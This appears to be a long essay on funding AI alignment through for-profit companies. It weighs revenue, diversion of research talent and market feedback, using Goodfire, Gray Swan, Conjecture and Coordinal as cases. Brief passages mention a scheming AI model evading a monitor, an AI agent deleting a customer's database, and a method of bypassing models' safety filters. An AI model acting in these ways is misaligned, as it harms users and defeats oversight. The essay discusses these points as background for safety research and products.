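Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, is probably the closest to what Conjecture's founders had in mind. It calls itself a research lab at its roots, and its stated mission is to make AI models that people can understand, debug and specify precisely. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* describes a $50 million round that came less than a year after the company's founding and included money from Anthropic. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced in February 2026 that investors had put in another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Work-Bench, one of the investors, says the two rounds were less than a year apart.

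That makes $200 million within about a year, the same amount as the yearly contract that Leahy had said would change his mind. So Leahy was right that investors would sometimes fund this kind of research on a scale that grant-makers were not offering in 2022. Raising that much took a team with a leading researcher from Google DeepMind and a chief executive who had already built a company with venture money.

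Goodfire's revenue is much less clear. The company names the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute (a biology research institute) and Microsoft as partners, and said it wanted a few more "design partners", meaning early customers who help shape a product, but it gave no revenue figure. Its $1.25 billion valuation is the price the new investors paid per share multiplied by the number of shares, so it reflects what they expect the company to earn one day rather than what it earns now. Goodfire can spend only the $150 million it raised.

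Goodfire's research budget may still be large. It uses the same platform for its own research and for customers, and it says it will keep investing in basic research on how neural networks work. Much of the research at a company like this is also product development, so the company could make a heavy loss in a year when its alignment research went very well. It is hard to decide how much of the work counts as alignment research. Goodfire has halved a language model's rate of false statements, and it has found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying the inside of a medical AI model. The first project has some bearing on alignment, while the second is a good result for medicine that helps alignment mainly by testing the methods.

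Gray Swan is harder to classify because its mission, to let the world use AI safely and securely, covers everyday security as well as safety research. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded it in 2023 after years of research on how AI systems fail under attack. It sells software that attacks a customer's AI system to find weaknesses, and software that monitors a system in use and blocks harmful behaviour. Gray Swan (2026) announced $40 million from investors that May. It said it had more than 20 customers and would use the money to hire, expand sales and work more closely with the leading AI developers.

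*Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, from a regional edition of Forbes, puts Gray Swan's valuation at $200 million and reports that leading AI developers supply most of its revenue, but gives no revenue figure. OpenAI became the first customer within a month of the company's launch. An ordinary alignment lab could not count on finding such a customer so quickly, because Gray Swan's founders were already famous among AI developers for a method of bypassing the safety filters on several companies' models. One of them, Kolter, later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Relying on a few large developers is also risky, because each of them can build its own tools or buy a competitor.

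OpenAI did the latter in March 2026, when it announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a startup less than two years old that makes open-source tools for testing AI applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026), Promptfoo had raised $23 million and employed just over 20 people, and OpenAI said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used its tools. Many of those companies may have used the free version. Neither side disclosed the price, but RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026) put Promptfoo's valuation in its 2025 funding round at about $85.5 million, so the founders may have done very well. The staff and technology went to OpenAI, which planned to build the testing into its own platform for business customers. If an alignment lab were sold this way, its founders could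 donate their proceeds, but they would no longer have an independent lab to fund.

Alice raised more than Gray Swan or Promptfoo. The Israeli company, formerly called ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing harmful material on the internet and now uses that archive to test AI models for developers including Anthropic and Google. *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) reports that the August round brought the company's total funding to $280 million. Its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company was worth close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers reported a value between $700 million and $800 million. Alice and Promptfoo are security firms that either moved into AI or developed alongside it. Their work may make AI systems safer, but neither set out to fund alignment research, so their success is weak evidence about whether an alignment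 organisation could do the same and keep its purpose.

All four companies are also included here because they did well enough to make the news. A fair estimate of B1 would include companies that raised a little money and disappeared, but founders seldom write about those in detail.

### The failure of Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research is an exception. It wanted to automate AI safety research. A researcher would type an instruction such as "replicate this result with that change", and the system would set up a computer, write the code, run the experiments and return a report. The founders expected AI to speed up all research and wanted safety research to benefit first.

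In autumn 2024, the one founder who stayed from start to finish completed MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, left a job as a machine-learning engineer and joined Catalyze, which helps people start AI safety organisations. A first partnership ended in January 2025. The founder and a new co-founder, Jacques, then spent most of the first half of the year writing grant applications and building a demonstration. They applied to a British government research agency, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Foresight Institute, but received no funding.

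In April 2025 a contact from a shared office put the team back in touch with a funder who had turned them down once before, and this time the funder agreed to invest. In total the team raised $125,000 through a SAFE, a contract in which an investor pays now and receives shares if the company raises money later. They had still not decided between a nonprofit and a company. They chose a company partly because grant-makers were slow to answer and partly because they thought only investors could fund rapid growth.

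More than half of the $125,000 went to computing and contractors. The rest could not have paid two salaries in the San Francisco area for more than six months, so the founder also spent about $5,000 a month from savings. In the summer they ran workshops on AI coding tools. In August they began building two prototypes, and in September they joined an accelerator (a short programme that prepares startups to raise money) while starting on another product, for overseeing AI agents. The founders in the accelerator's AI safety group all concluded that investors would mainly fund security software that sits between an AI model and its users, and that anyone who wanted substantial funding would have to give up much of their safety plan. This is consistent with what Gray Swan, Promptfoo and Alice sell.

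Jacques left in October. The founder gave up on the commercial direction, started again with another partner, Leo, and opened talks with Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving. After Leo left in late January 2026, the founder worked alone on two last projects. One was RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks that measure how well AI agents do machine-learning research. In a month, and for about $30,000 of computing, the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 matches the benchmark's reference solutions. The other was the app itself, which a friend tried in February and couldn't work out how to use.

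Coefficient Giving asked for a budget for a related project on automatically replicating research. The founder requested $1 million for a year to cover three engineers or researchers, contractors, a part-time operations chief and $250,000 of computing. In April the foundation declined, citing too little research experience. By then the founder was exhausted and had decided to stop.

Larger companies had been catching up the whole time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made the team's early agent software obsolete and later took over most of the functions of another of the team's tools. Newer AI models soon matched or beat the RE-Bench results. The founder concluded that developers with far more engineers would build most useful safety tools by default, and faster than an outsider could. If so, the direct safety benefit, S, is small even when a tool works.

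Coordinal shows more about the cost of reaching customers than about what they would pay, since it never had a finished product to sell. Two of the three partnerships broke up after the company had a plan, the founder rarely showed anyone unfinished work, and the team kept changing products. Better managers might have avoided some of this. Still, the founder was doing three jobs at once, which would have cost nearly $1 million a year at industry rates. Counting that labour as a cost of reaching customers adds about $1.5 million over eighteen months, twelve times what the company raised.

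Coordinal's founders sought grants before and after they took investment, and every funder refused, so the case doesn't show that grants would have been the better choice. B0 was zero, and even $125,000 was more than the alternative. One founder later suspected that a sum this small can do harm, because it keeps a team going without being enough to do the work. Taking a job at an existing organisation might have been a better use of those eighteen months than relying on either grants or investment, but the usual comparison between the two omits that option.

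### Does a large market help?

People who favour safety companies often argue from the size of the market. Eric, Goodfire's chief executive, made this argument before founding the company, in the LessWrong post *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*. He guessed from comparisons with finance and cybersecurity that companies would spend a "mid to high single digit" percentage of their AI budgets on managing risk and following rules. He expected this spending to grow with AI budgets and thought it could support big businesses.

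In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston points to cybersecurity, now an industry of about $300 billion, which has helped internet commerce grow by making customers trust it. Ralston runs a fund that invests in AI safety startups and so has a stake in the comparison. Apart, a research organisation that runs AI safety hackathons, made a similar argument in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*. It compared the $67 billion a year that investors were then putting into AI development with $250 million for AI safety, and took the gap as a sign of a large commercial opportunity.

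The comparison with cybersecurity is a reasonable way to forecast total spending on safety products. Companies pay to avoid leaks, lawsuits and embarrassment, and AI agents that can read private data and act on it give them more to worry about. But it is harder to infer one lab's research budget from that total.

Suppose companies spend $100 billion on AI in a year and 5% of that, or $5 billion, on managing its risks. Their own employees do much of this work, and large software and security firms sell most of the rest, leaving 10%, or $500 million, for independent startups. An alignment lab that does well wins 2% of this, or $10 million in revenue. If building and selling the product takes 80% of the revenue, the lab has $2 million left for research, which is less than the $3 million grant in the earlier example. To match the grant, the lab would need $15 million in revenue at the same 20%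 margin, or a 30% margin on its $10 million. These percentages are invented, but the forecasts leave out each of these steps.

A commenter on Apart's post objected to the first step, saying that the $67 billion probably included a good deal of safety-related spending. In the commenter's own job, which had nothing to do with alignment, most AI work already went into things like reliability, security and monitoring. Someone replying for Apart agreed. Part of the market is therefore already taken by companies' own staff, whom an outside lab's products would have to replace.

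A growing market attracts stronger competitors, so a small company won't necessarily keep its share. Promptfoo's technology is going into OpenAI's platform, and Dina notes that SentinelOne, a listed security company, has bought a stake in Alice. In the post, Eric expected developers of leading models to want testing services but called that market small, with large contracts from a few customers. Eric also warned that anyone selling evaluations would compete with nonprofits that offered them for free, and said that any venture-backed company has a fairly low chance of success.

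A forecast for the whole industry is therefore weak evidence of what one lab could earn. A few customers who have paid for a trial and want to renew would be better evidence, and the lab's founders can look for them before moving half the staff. Apart suggested waiting to grow until a product brings in about $1 million a year. At a 20% margin, that would leave $200,000 for research, which might not cover one researcher at the salaries Conjecture offered.

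## Does product work draw people away from alignment research?

A product can pay for several researchers and still not be worthwhile if it takes up the best researchers' time. In the invented example, when research value was proportional to money, the lab did better with its product than with the grant only if diversion stayed below 37.5%. Nobody seems to have measured diversion at a real alignment organisation. But people who have run such organisations have described how it happens, and Conjecture's history partly tests Leahy's promise that separate teams would prevent it.

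Diversion covers losses such as the days a senior researcher spends on customer calls, or a good project the lab drops because no customer wants it. It excludes the product team's salaries, which already come out of the research budget, B1, and would otherwise be counted twice.

### How a product changes a lab

Product work draws people away from alignment research most visibly through hiring. Separate teams can work well for salespeople and web developers, most of whom would never have done alignment research. Keeping teams separate is harder with engineers who can train language models, because both sides of the company need them. The size of the product team is therefore a poor measure of how many people research loses. A company may hire ten salespeople without taking anyone from research, but moving one interpretability researcher to help finish a late product may delay a whole research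 project by months.

Founders' time matters too, because founders make up much of a small lab's staff. Conjecture started in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. If the founders of a lab that size spend half their time on customers and investors, the lab loses nearly a fifth of its working hours. The loss to research is probably larger, since the founders also decide which projects to start and which to abandon.

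Research can drift away from alignment even if nobody changes jobs. Around the end of 2023, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, gave an example in a comment on Eric's post about for-profit alignment organisations. A company sets out to test the most advanced models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. It soon notices that only a few developers build such models, while many more firms use weaker ones and would pay well for tests of their applications. If the company turns to those firms, it is still doing testing and its staff may hardly notice the change, but the work has much less to do with extreme risk. Not every company drifts this way. Gray Swan reportedly gets most of its revenue from leading developers.

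A lab that sells what it learns also has a reason to hide its findings from competitors, although much of the value of alignment research comes from other people using it. Conjecture kept its research and models private by default from the beginning, but Leahy gave a different reason. He said serious alignment work was almost certain to turn up ways of making AI more capable. A nonprofit could adopt the same policy for the same reason, so secrecy counts as diversion only if the product caused it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab withheld a finding because it was dangerous or because it was commercially valuable, and the staff may also find this hard to judge after a few years of selling products.

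Bringing in people because of the product is probably the hardest step to reverse. Hobbhahn pointed out that some investors will have invested only because of the product, and some employees will only want to ship software. A founder who later wants to close the product and return to research has to disappoint all of them.

### Hobbhahn's warning and the reply to it

In Hobbhahn's main example, which was close to Conjecture's plan, an organisation builds a product purely to subsidise safety research. It eventually has to decide where to put its most talented people, and it chooses the product, because the product is useful to the research or because the company will close without it. Hobbhahn thought the pull of venture capital, status and growth was much more tangible than the pull of safety.

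He also feared that each decision would look reasonable to the founders when they made it. More profit can help a lab grow and attract talent, so a founder can defend almost any step towards the product as a step towards safety. Suppose a lab moves a tenth of its remaining research effort to the product every year. No single decision looks like giving up on alignment, but after five years the lab has moved 41% of its original research effort to the product, and the hypothetical lab would be better off with its grant.

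Hobbhahn still thought profitable safety work was possible but hard, and later made a case for safety products himself. He thought founders should be confident that profit and safety will remain compatible when things go badly, build a team that can resist the pull of profit, and take money only from funders who fully accept the mission. Eric agreed that the business model mattered a great deal, and added that an organisation's governance might matter too.

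Another commenter in the thread objected that all these points amount to saying that people could do better alignment work if they didn't have to worry about profits. The commenter agreed with that, but said it only helps people who have another source of money, and most don't, because alignment funding is scarce. They asked whether the alternative was to work a day job and do alignment at night.

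In the earlier sum, this reply sets B0 to zero. Diversion then can't make the product path worse than the grants path, because a lab that loses 80% of its research value to a product still does more research than no lab would. This is correct for a lab that couldn't exist without a product, and it fits Coordinal. But if the researchers could get jobs at an existing nonprofit, a heavily diverted startup's research should be compared with the research they would do there. Diversion also gets worse over time in Hobbhahn's account, so a lab that starts with no alternative to products may still be strongly attached to them three years later, when somebody offers a grant.

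### Why measurable work crowds out research

Economists have a standard model of this kind of problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces it with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't measure.

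In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides their effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. The worker is happy to do a certain amount of work for a flat wage, and has no financial reason to prefer either task, so they divide their time as the employer asks. Once pay depends on the measured task, every hour spent on the other one costs the worker money, so they stop doing it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer's best choice is to pay a flat wage and offer no reward for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that this holds even if the worker doesn't mind taking risks with their income.

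Most cases are less extreme. Suppose an hour of product work is worth p to the lab, an hour of research is worth r, and each extra hour of product work displaces k hours of research. If the employer can measure product work accurately, the best reward for an hour of it comes to

p − k × r

Suppose an hour of product work has a value p of 1, an hour of research has a value r of 2, and each hour of product work displaces k hours of research. If product work displaces no research, the reward for an hour of it should be 1, its full value. If each hour displaces half an hour of research, the best reward is zero, even though the product work is useful. If it displaces a full hour, the reward is −1, and the lab should discourage product work. The value of k can also be negative, when work on one task makes the other easier. If an hour of product work leads to an extra half-hour of research, perhaps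 because both use the same software, the reward should rise to 2.

Revenue is among the easiest things for a company to measure, and its founders, investors and bank all read the monthly figure in the same way. Progress on alignment, by contrast, may not be visible for years, and experts disagree about whether the same results show any. Even a busy research team can find it hard to tell whether it has made progress. When Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) posted Conjecture's retrospective on the Alignment Forum, a reader, Ben Pace, praised them for separating "we shipped things we like" from "we made progress on alignment".

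A lab that depends on sales is in a worse position than the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. That employer chooses how strongly to reward the measured task, whereas the lab's customers and investors decide how much a sale is worth. A founder can pay every researcher a flat salary, but if the company has four months of money left, everybody knows their jobs depend on product work. The reward for product work is strongest when the lab is struggling, which is when Hobbhahn expected the best people to move.

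Holmstrom and Milgrom's results on job design give Leahy some support. They found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one person's job and hard-to-measure tasks in another's, and reward results strongly only in the measurable job. A lab with separate product and research teams divides tasks in this way. They also found that an employer should restrict side activities most severely when the main job is hard to measure, so a lab might sensibly forbid its researchers to do any product work, even if a few hours of it would help.

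Their evidence comes from business rather than research. They cite studies of the electronics industry, where firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents when each person's sales were hard to measure. They also note that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for profit or sales, while franchise owners in the same chain keep at least 90% of their sales revenue. These patterns fit the theory, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a lab.

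The pull of product work may be weaker at an alignment organisation, because many alignment researchers took their jobs for moral reasons. In *Job Design and Incentives*, Balmaceda (2011) analysed a related model in which firms narrow people's jobs to stop them from neglecting poorly rewarded tasks. Firms in the model have less need to do this when moral standards motivate the workers. A researcher who cares about extreme risk won't abandon a promising experiment for a bonus, but might abandon it to save the company that funds everyone else's experiments, and would feel responsible in doing so. Moral motivation therefore protects a lab less from the chain of reasonable decisions Hobbhahn describes than from greed.

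Even with separate teams, someone above them has to decide how many people each team gets, and that person is still responsible for both revenue and research.

### What happened at Conjecture

Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors, and grew to at least 22 people. In early 2023 it released Verbalize, a program that transcribes recorded speech. That June, anonymous critics published an assessment of the company on the Effective Altruism Forum. They found Verbalize easy to use but no more powerful than existing free models, and thought it had not yet sold well. They estimated that about a third of Conjecture's team was working on products.

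Verbalize was the kind of product Leahy had described in 2022, ordinary software built to make money, with no direct connection to alignment. A third of 22 people is about seven. If those seven joined to build products and would never have worked on alignment, their salaries came out of the research budget but nobody was drawn away from alignment research. If several of them were engineers who could have run experiments, the work drew away a substantial amount of research talent. The estimate came from outsiders and doesn't show which case applies.

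Conjecture saw a draft of the critique before publication and called it a "hit piece". Its leaders said the draft contained inaccuracies and criticised strategies they had already dropped, and they declined to answer it line by line. They agreed that their research output had been weak and said they had already admitted this in public. Their reply did not address the estimate of a third. The critics softened some of their wording but kept their main claims, including that Conjecture had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety.

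The critics also said, citing confidential sources, that Conjecture had described itself to investors as more focused on products than it had to alignment funders. But a commenter who had asked current and former staff had the impression that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce extreme risk. Outsiders can't settle this, but it matters because investors who believe they have bought part of a product company will expect it to focus on products, whatever the founders intended.

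In its first eight months, Conjecture worked mainly on interpretability and on theories of how language models behave. From November 2022 it moved to cognitive emulation, a plan to build AI systems that reason in human-like steps, so that people can know what the systems can and can't do. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, the lead author of an early Conjecture post on sparse autoencoders, a method of splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The two people behind *simulators*, probably the company's best-liked piece of theory, also left in late 2022.

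The loss to alignment research may have been considerable. The critics thought most of Conjecture's early research was poor, but the commenter who defended Conjecture knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of it. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), a former Conjecture researcher recalls getting into interpretability there and helping to start the boom in sparse autoencoders. Conjecture gave up this work shortly before it became popular.

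These departures followed a change from one research agenda to another, so they do not prove that products drew people away from research. Researchers who have spent a year on interpretability may well leave a lab that stops doing it. Conjecture's *2 Years*, published in February 2024, gives a scientific reason for the change. The team had tried interpretability, simulators and much else, and found cognitive emulation after many months of dead ends. A nonprofit could have changed its agenda for the same reason and lost the same people.

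Commercial hopes may still have influenced the choice, because cognitive emulation turned out to be much easier to sell than interpretability. Conjecture wrote in *Our Story* that the approach matched what users and businesses were asking for, which was models that behave predictably. The same page describes a single team of researchers and engineers who built the company's language models, developed cognitive emulation on top of them, and helped customers benefit from it. Conjecture's next product, Tactics, let users write software with AI and review every step. Conjecture called it the foundation of cognitive emulation and offered to build custom systems for selected businesses on the same basis.

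The separation that Leahy promised therefore seems to have held for Verbalize and ended with Tactics. This could have been an improvement, because if people can control cognitive emulation systems as well as Conjecture hoped, a customer who relies on one is also testing an alignment idea, and k in the formula above is negative. It could equally have been the drift that Hobbhahn described, in which a lab comes to prefer the version of its research that customers like. In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software, and within two weeks it published instructions for using Tactics to make a text-based game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft. Two tutorials don't take long to write, but these were meant to attract software developers and had little to do with controlling advanced AI.

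Campaigning also competed with research for the founders' time. Leahy spent much of 2023 talking to politicians and journalists about the danger of AI, and he and Alfour later helped to write *The Compendium*, a collection of arguments about the risks of AGI. Leahy had wanted to turn a billion dollars into many alignment teams, but in March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI, as its US director. Campaigning may therefore explain some of the research Conjecture didn't do, and the research may also have been very hard.

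### Grants divert people too

Conjecture's experience suggests that a lab funded by grants also loses research time, though the earlier sum applied this diversion only to the product path. In August 2022 the company shared its plans and documents with the staff of the FTX Future Fund and about 15 regrantors, people authorised to give away some of the fund's money. They discussed Conjecture's strategy at length in a shared chat channel. The company later called this a deeper audit than almost any other alignment organisation had been through. The team also spent a month of that year in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many funders and researchers were, with up to 11 staff in one shared office on a single day. They spent some of that time talking about research, which is useful in itself, but Conjecture was also raising money.

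According to its critics, Conjecture had hoped that investors sympathetic to alignment would fund it to become a research organisation, and it turned further towards ordinary venture capital when most of that fundraising failed. If they are right, Conjecture did some of its later product work only because it couldn't raise enough money from alignment funders.

Funders can also change what a lab studies, for the same reason that customers can. A grant-maker can't see alignment progress directly and has to judge a lab by its posts, papers and reputation. Research that produces these quickly is easier to fund than a long investigation that may yield nothing. Conjecture tried to make its research easy for funders to follow, but this doesn't seem to have worked, since the critics, who were roughly the intended audience, still found many of the posts hard to understand.

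The commenter who defended Conjecture objected to judging exploratory labs by their early results. A lab looking for one big discovery will have little to show until it succeeds, and if funders punish this, researchers will choose small, safe projects instead. The critics asked how else anyone could evaluate an organisation, and thought $10 million and a team of 20 were a lot to devote to speculation. Both have a point. Funders will waste money if they ignore results, but if they look only at recent ones, labs will aim for results that impress funders rather than ones that advance alignment.

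The effect on the comparison is large. Suppose the invented lab, if it runs on grants, loses 20% of its research value to applications, reports and projects chosen to please funders. In the proportional case, the product path is then ahead as long as its own diversion is below 50%, up from 37.5%. In the square-root case, grants were slightly ahead even when products caused no diversion, but now the product path is ahead if its diversion is below about 18%. The 20% is invented, and a startup also spends time persuading investors, which should count as part of its diversion. But a lab that counts diversion only for the startup will choose grants too often.

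An hour spent on a grant application is usually less of a loss to alignment research than an hour spent on a transcription program such as Verbalize. The applicant has to explain how the research would reduce extreme risk, and a well-informed reviewer may notice a mistake in the plan, whereas Verbalize's customers had no reason to care about the research. Research that a lab has changed to suit its funders is also still alignment research, unless the funders' judgement is very bad.

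How much a grant diverts researchers depends heavily on its terms. A five-year grant with no conditions on results is close to the flat wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because the lab gains nothing by neglecting work that is hard to measure. A one-year grant that the funder renews on the strength of recent papers is closer to paying teachers by test scores. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes how his research moved from pay for performance alone to the many other ways firms influence what people work on. A funder can use some of these too. It can learn about progress that doesn't yet appear in any paper by visiting the lab, reading unfinished work and talking to the junior staff, though this also takes up researchers' time.

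## Do customers pay for work that reduces extreme risk?

Conjecture's transcription program, Verbalize, could have helped with alignment only by funding research. An accurate transcript doesn't make anyone safer from advanced AI, so the program's direct safety value, S in the earlier sum, was zero. A program that monitors AI agents and stops them from deleting files or leaking passwords may be worth more than its revenue, because each customer who installs it might reduce the risk slightly, and its developers learn how agents go wrong.

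Customers buy protection from failures that cost them money now, but extreme risk comes mainly from failures that no customer has yet experienced.

### When do selling and safety overlap?

In January 2026, about two years after warning that products pull labs away from their goals, Hobbhahn published *The case for AGI safety products*. His company, Apollo, was becoming a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and had started to build software that monitors AI coding agents, so he was defending its plan. He argued that safety products are a good idea if and only if market incentives are close enough to the aim of reducing extreme risk. In that case, customers' reactions help a lab improve its safety work faster. Otherwise, he thought products were harmful because they give the lab a reason to do less useful work.

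He used "AGI" to mean systems that can competently run research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. He was less sure that the argument held for far more capable systems. His candidate products were tools for testing AI models, monitoring agents, interpreting models' internals, attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and improving computer security.

The argument holds only if safety work on today's systems still helps with later ones, which Hobbhahn called transfer in time. He expects the first systems that can automate AI research to be transformers, the design behind current language models, with much more training and perhaps better memory. If so, developers could adapt today's testing tools far more quickly than they could build new ones. Later models will probably still write code that people can read, even if their reasoning becomes unreadable. Hobbhahn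 acknowledged that his case relies heavily on the assumption of transfer. A researcher who thinks AGI safety needs a theoretical breakthrough has no reason to accept that assumption.

Fixing what ordinary customers complain about must also help with rare, severe failures. Few companies worry that a model will scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate), but many want to stop models from leaking private data. Sometimes one solution helps with both problems. For example, strict limits on what each account can open will hinder both a dishonest employee and a misaligned AI model. In other cases both problems need the same method, so a lab that learns to build an accurate monitor for common errors could adapt it to dangerous ones. Common errors also provide much more data, so the lab can test ideas faster.

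Hobbhahn thinks the overlap has grown since late 2024, when researchers began to observe mild versions of failures that theorists had predicted, including scheming. Ordinary users now encounter some of these failures too. He mentions an incident at the coding platform Replit, where an AI agent deleted a database.

Access limits are his more convincing example, because an account without permission to open a file can't open it, whatever the motives of the person or model using it. Monitors are harder to judge, because an agent that leaks a password by accident doesn't try to hide it, while a scheming model may know what the monitor looks for. Customers would also hardly notice whether a monitor caught such a model. Suppose agents make 10,000 ordinary mistakes in a month and deliberately deceive their users three times. A monitor that catches every mistake and misses every deception still catches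 99.97% of the failures. Learning to catch the three deceptions might be the most valuable thing the lab could do, but it would raise the catch rate customers see by only 0.03 percentage points.

A widely used monitor could still help researchers in a way that customers don't pay for. One reader of Hobbhahn's post pointed out that it might collect reproducible examples of misaligned behaviour in realistic tasks, which many alignment projects lack. The examples might contain customers' private code, which the reader saw as an obstacle.

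Transfer raises S and reduces diversion, because researchers can use what the product team learns. Suppose a lab moves four of its ten equally good researchers to a monitoring product. If half of what they learn will apply to later systems, and 30% of that also applies to severe failures, the lab recovers 15% of their work. That is equivalent to 0.6 of a researcher, so diversion falls from 40% to 34%. If the two shares are instead 80% and 75%, the lab recovers the work of 2.4 researchers and diversion falls to 16%.

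For the invented lab, 16% and 34% diversion are both below the 37.5% limit in the proportional case, although 34% is close to it. On the square-root curve, the lab also needs a direct safety benefit, S. With 16% diversion, S must be worth about 18% of the research the grant would have funded, and with 34% diversion, about 35%. A product with poor transfer therefore has to do more good for its customers, but poor transfer makes this less likely.

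Hobbhahn excluded a good deal of alignment work from his argument. He thought market feedback would harm theoretical research, such as agent foundations (the mathematics of how goal-directed systems reason and act), because a lab with no business case would have to switch to work that had one. He thought most AI governance work should stay in nonprofits for a similar reason. Some good safety research might also make a small profit but never grow enough to interest investors, and would better suit a small consultancy or a nonprofit.

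Hobbhahn still thought even promising products risked drifting away from safety. He gave a new example of a company that sells safety tests to AI developers, then finds that they will pay more for capability tests or for simulated tasks to train their models on. He admitted he worried that he would justify such changes to himself.

He thought monitoring was the most obvious candidate for a product that both sells and reduces extreme risk, but added that this had "not yet been verified in practice". Coordinal's founders found that investors would mainly fund security software, which suggests that they expect such products to sell. The investors' interest is little evidence that the products will work against a model trying to evade them.

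One reader thought Hobbhahn was asking too much of a young company. Successful startups often change direction at least once, the reader argued, so founders should build whatever sells and return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. The first product would then no longer have to reduce risk, which would put the company in the same position as Conjecture with Verbalize. The plan might work, but the revenue would have to make up for all the work diverted from safety.

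### What does a sale tell a lab?

Some people value sales for the information they provide as well as the money. Dave Orr, who has worked with charities' boards and in private companies, argued in a forum discussion that nonprofits easily end up doing things that sound good to funders but have no effect on the world. Their results are hard to measure and funders typically decide only once a year, whereas a business finds out quickly whether anyone wants what it makes.

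BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses and encourages people to found companies, has made a similar case in an essay. If a product doesn't sell, people haven't heard of it, don't think it is worth the price or don't want it, and the founders have to respond. Research that nobody uses can continue for years as long as grant-makers and other researchers find it persuasive. One of the essay's two writers was building an AI safety company at the time, so he had a stake in the conclusion but also some experience of the subject.

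Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, replied to Orr that customers' feedback shows only whether a product solves their immediate problems. A lab that listens to them will get good at making things that sell, which doesn't help if those things don't make AI safer. She agreed that nonprofits also change their work to please funders, but she expected the distortion to be much smaller because funders usually want to improve the world. She advised trying a nonprofit first and considering a company if the few funders able to pay for the work turned it down.

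Orr answered that a lab could build an excellent test for whether an AI agent can act autonomously, but would accomplish nothing if no AI developer adopted it. Woods accepted that profit and impact are more closely related in such a case, but said the test might still have nothing to do with extreme risk.

Developers have to use a test of this kind, and it has to measure something that matters. Sales are good evidence of use, because they show that the test runs on a developer's systems, finishes in time and produces results that somebody wants. Whether sales are also evidence that the test measures something that matters depends on what developers look for when they choose one.

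Suppose half of all such tests are good at detecting dangerous behaviour. If developers buy 40% of the good tests and 20% of the bad ones, a sale raises the chance that a test is good from 50% to 67%. If they buy the same share of each, the chance stays at 50%. If they prefer tests that their models pass easily, they may buy 20% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, and a sale then lowers the chance to 33%. The lab does need to know whether developers use its test, as Orr argues, but Woods is right that it can't learn from sales alone whether the test is good.

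A lab can also learn how people use its tools without charging for them. Hobbhahn praises Inspect and Docent, two tools that nonprofit organisations develop for testing AI models and examining what agents do. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by themselves. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), this has become a standard way to compare agents. A price adds some information, since people will try a free tool they would never pay for. But a nonprofit that counts its users and asks former users why they stopped can get much of the feedback Orr wants.

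Woods has a stronger case on theoretical research. Suppose a team is trying to prove what sort of goals a highly capable system would keep as it learned. Nobody will buy the proof, whether it is brilliant or mistaken, so a team that treated a lack of customers as a sign of failure would abandon good and bad ideas equally. Orr's worry still applies, because theorists can spend years on a question that turns out not to matter. They need criticism from other researchers, and funders who will eventually stop funding unproductive ideas. Orr thought customer feedback mattered most for work like testing and auditing, and perhaps little for policy work. BlueDot accepted that plenty of necessary research would never find a buyer.

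### Would another company have built it?

If customers badly want a product, other companies will want to sell it too. One reader of Hobbhahn's post argued that alignment work can have a "negative alignment tax", meaning that it makes AI systems more valuable to businesses by making them more reliable. If so, AI developers and ordinary software firms already have a reason to do the work. Another reader, who was thinking of building monitors, suggested asking whether an AI company that cared about safety only as far as it made money would build the same thing. If it would, the alignment organisation can take credit only for making the product available earlier or making it better.

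Hobbhahn had several reasons to expect purely profit-seeking firms to arrive late and build worse tools. He thought the market for AGI safety products was not yet obvious enough to guarantee that somebody would enter it, and that it might take years to develop without a deliberate effort to create it. The people who understand the risks best mostly work at nonprofits or leading AI developers, and a new firm would struggle to match their experience. A firm that only responds to customers' complaints also can't prepare for a disaster that hasn't happened. He expected firms without a mission to move into more profitable products that have less to do with safety.

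BlueDot supports the claim about delay with the history of Stripe. Businesses could take payments online from the 1990s, but Stripe didn't offer its much simpler service until 2010. The example shows that a profitable opportunity can go unused for years, but it is weak evidence about AI, where many more investors are now looking for such opportunities and developers caught up with Coordinal within months.

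Suppose a lab's monitor does one unit of good a year for five years. If a rival would otherwise have launched an equally good monitor after two years, the lab can count two units, because customers would have had the other three anyway. If the rival's monitor would have been only 60% as good, it would have provided 1.8 units over those three years, so the lab can count 3.2. If the rival would have launched this weaker monitor after six months, the lab can still count 2.3 units, mostly because its own monitor is better.

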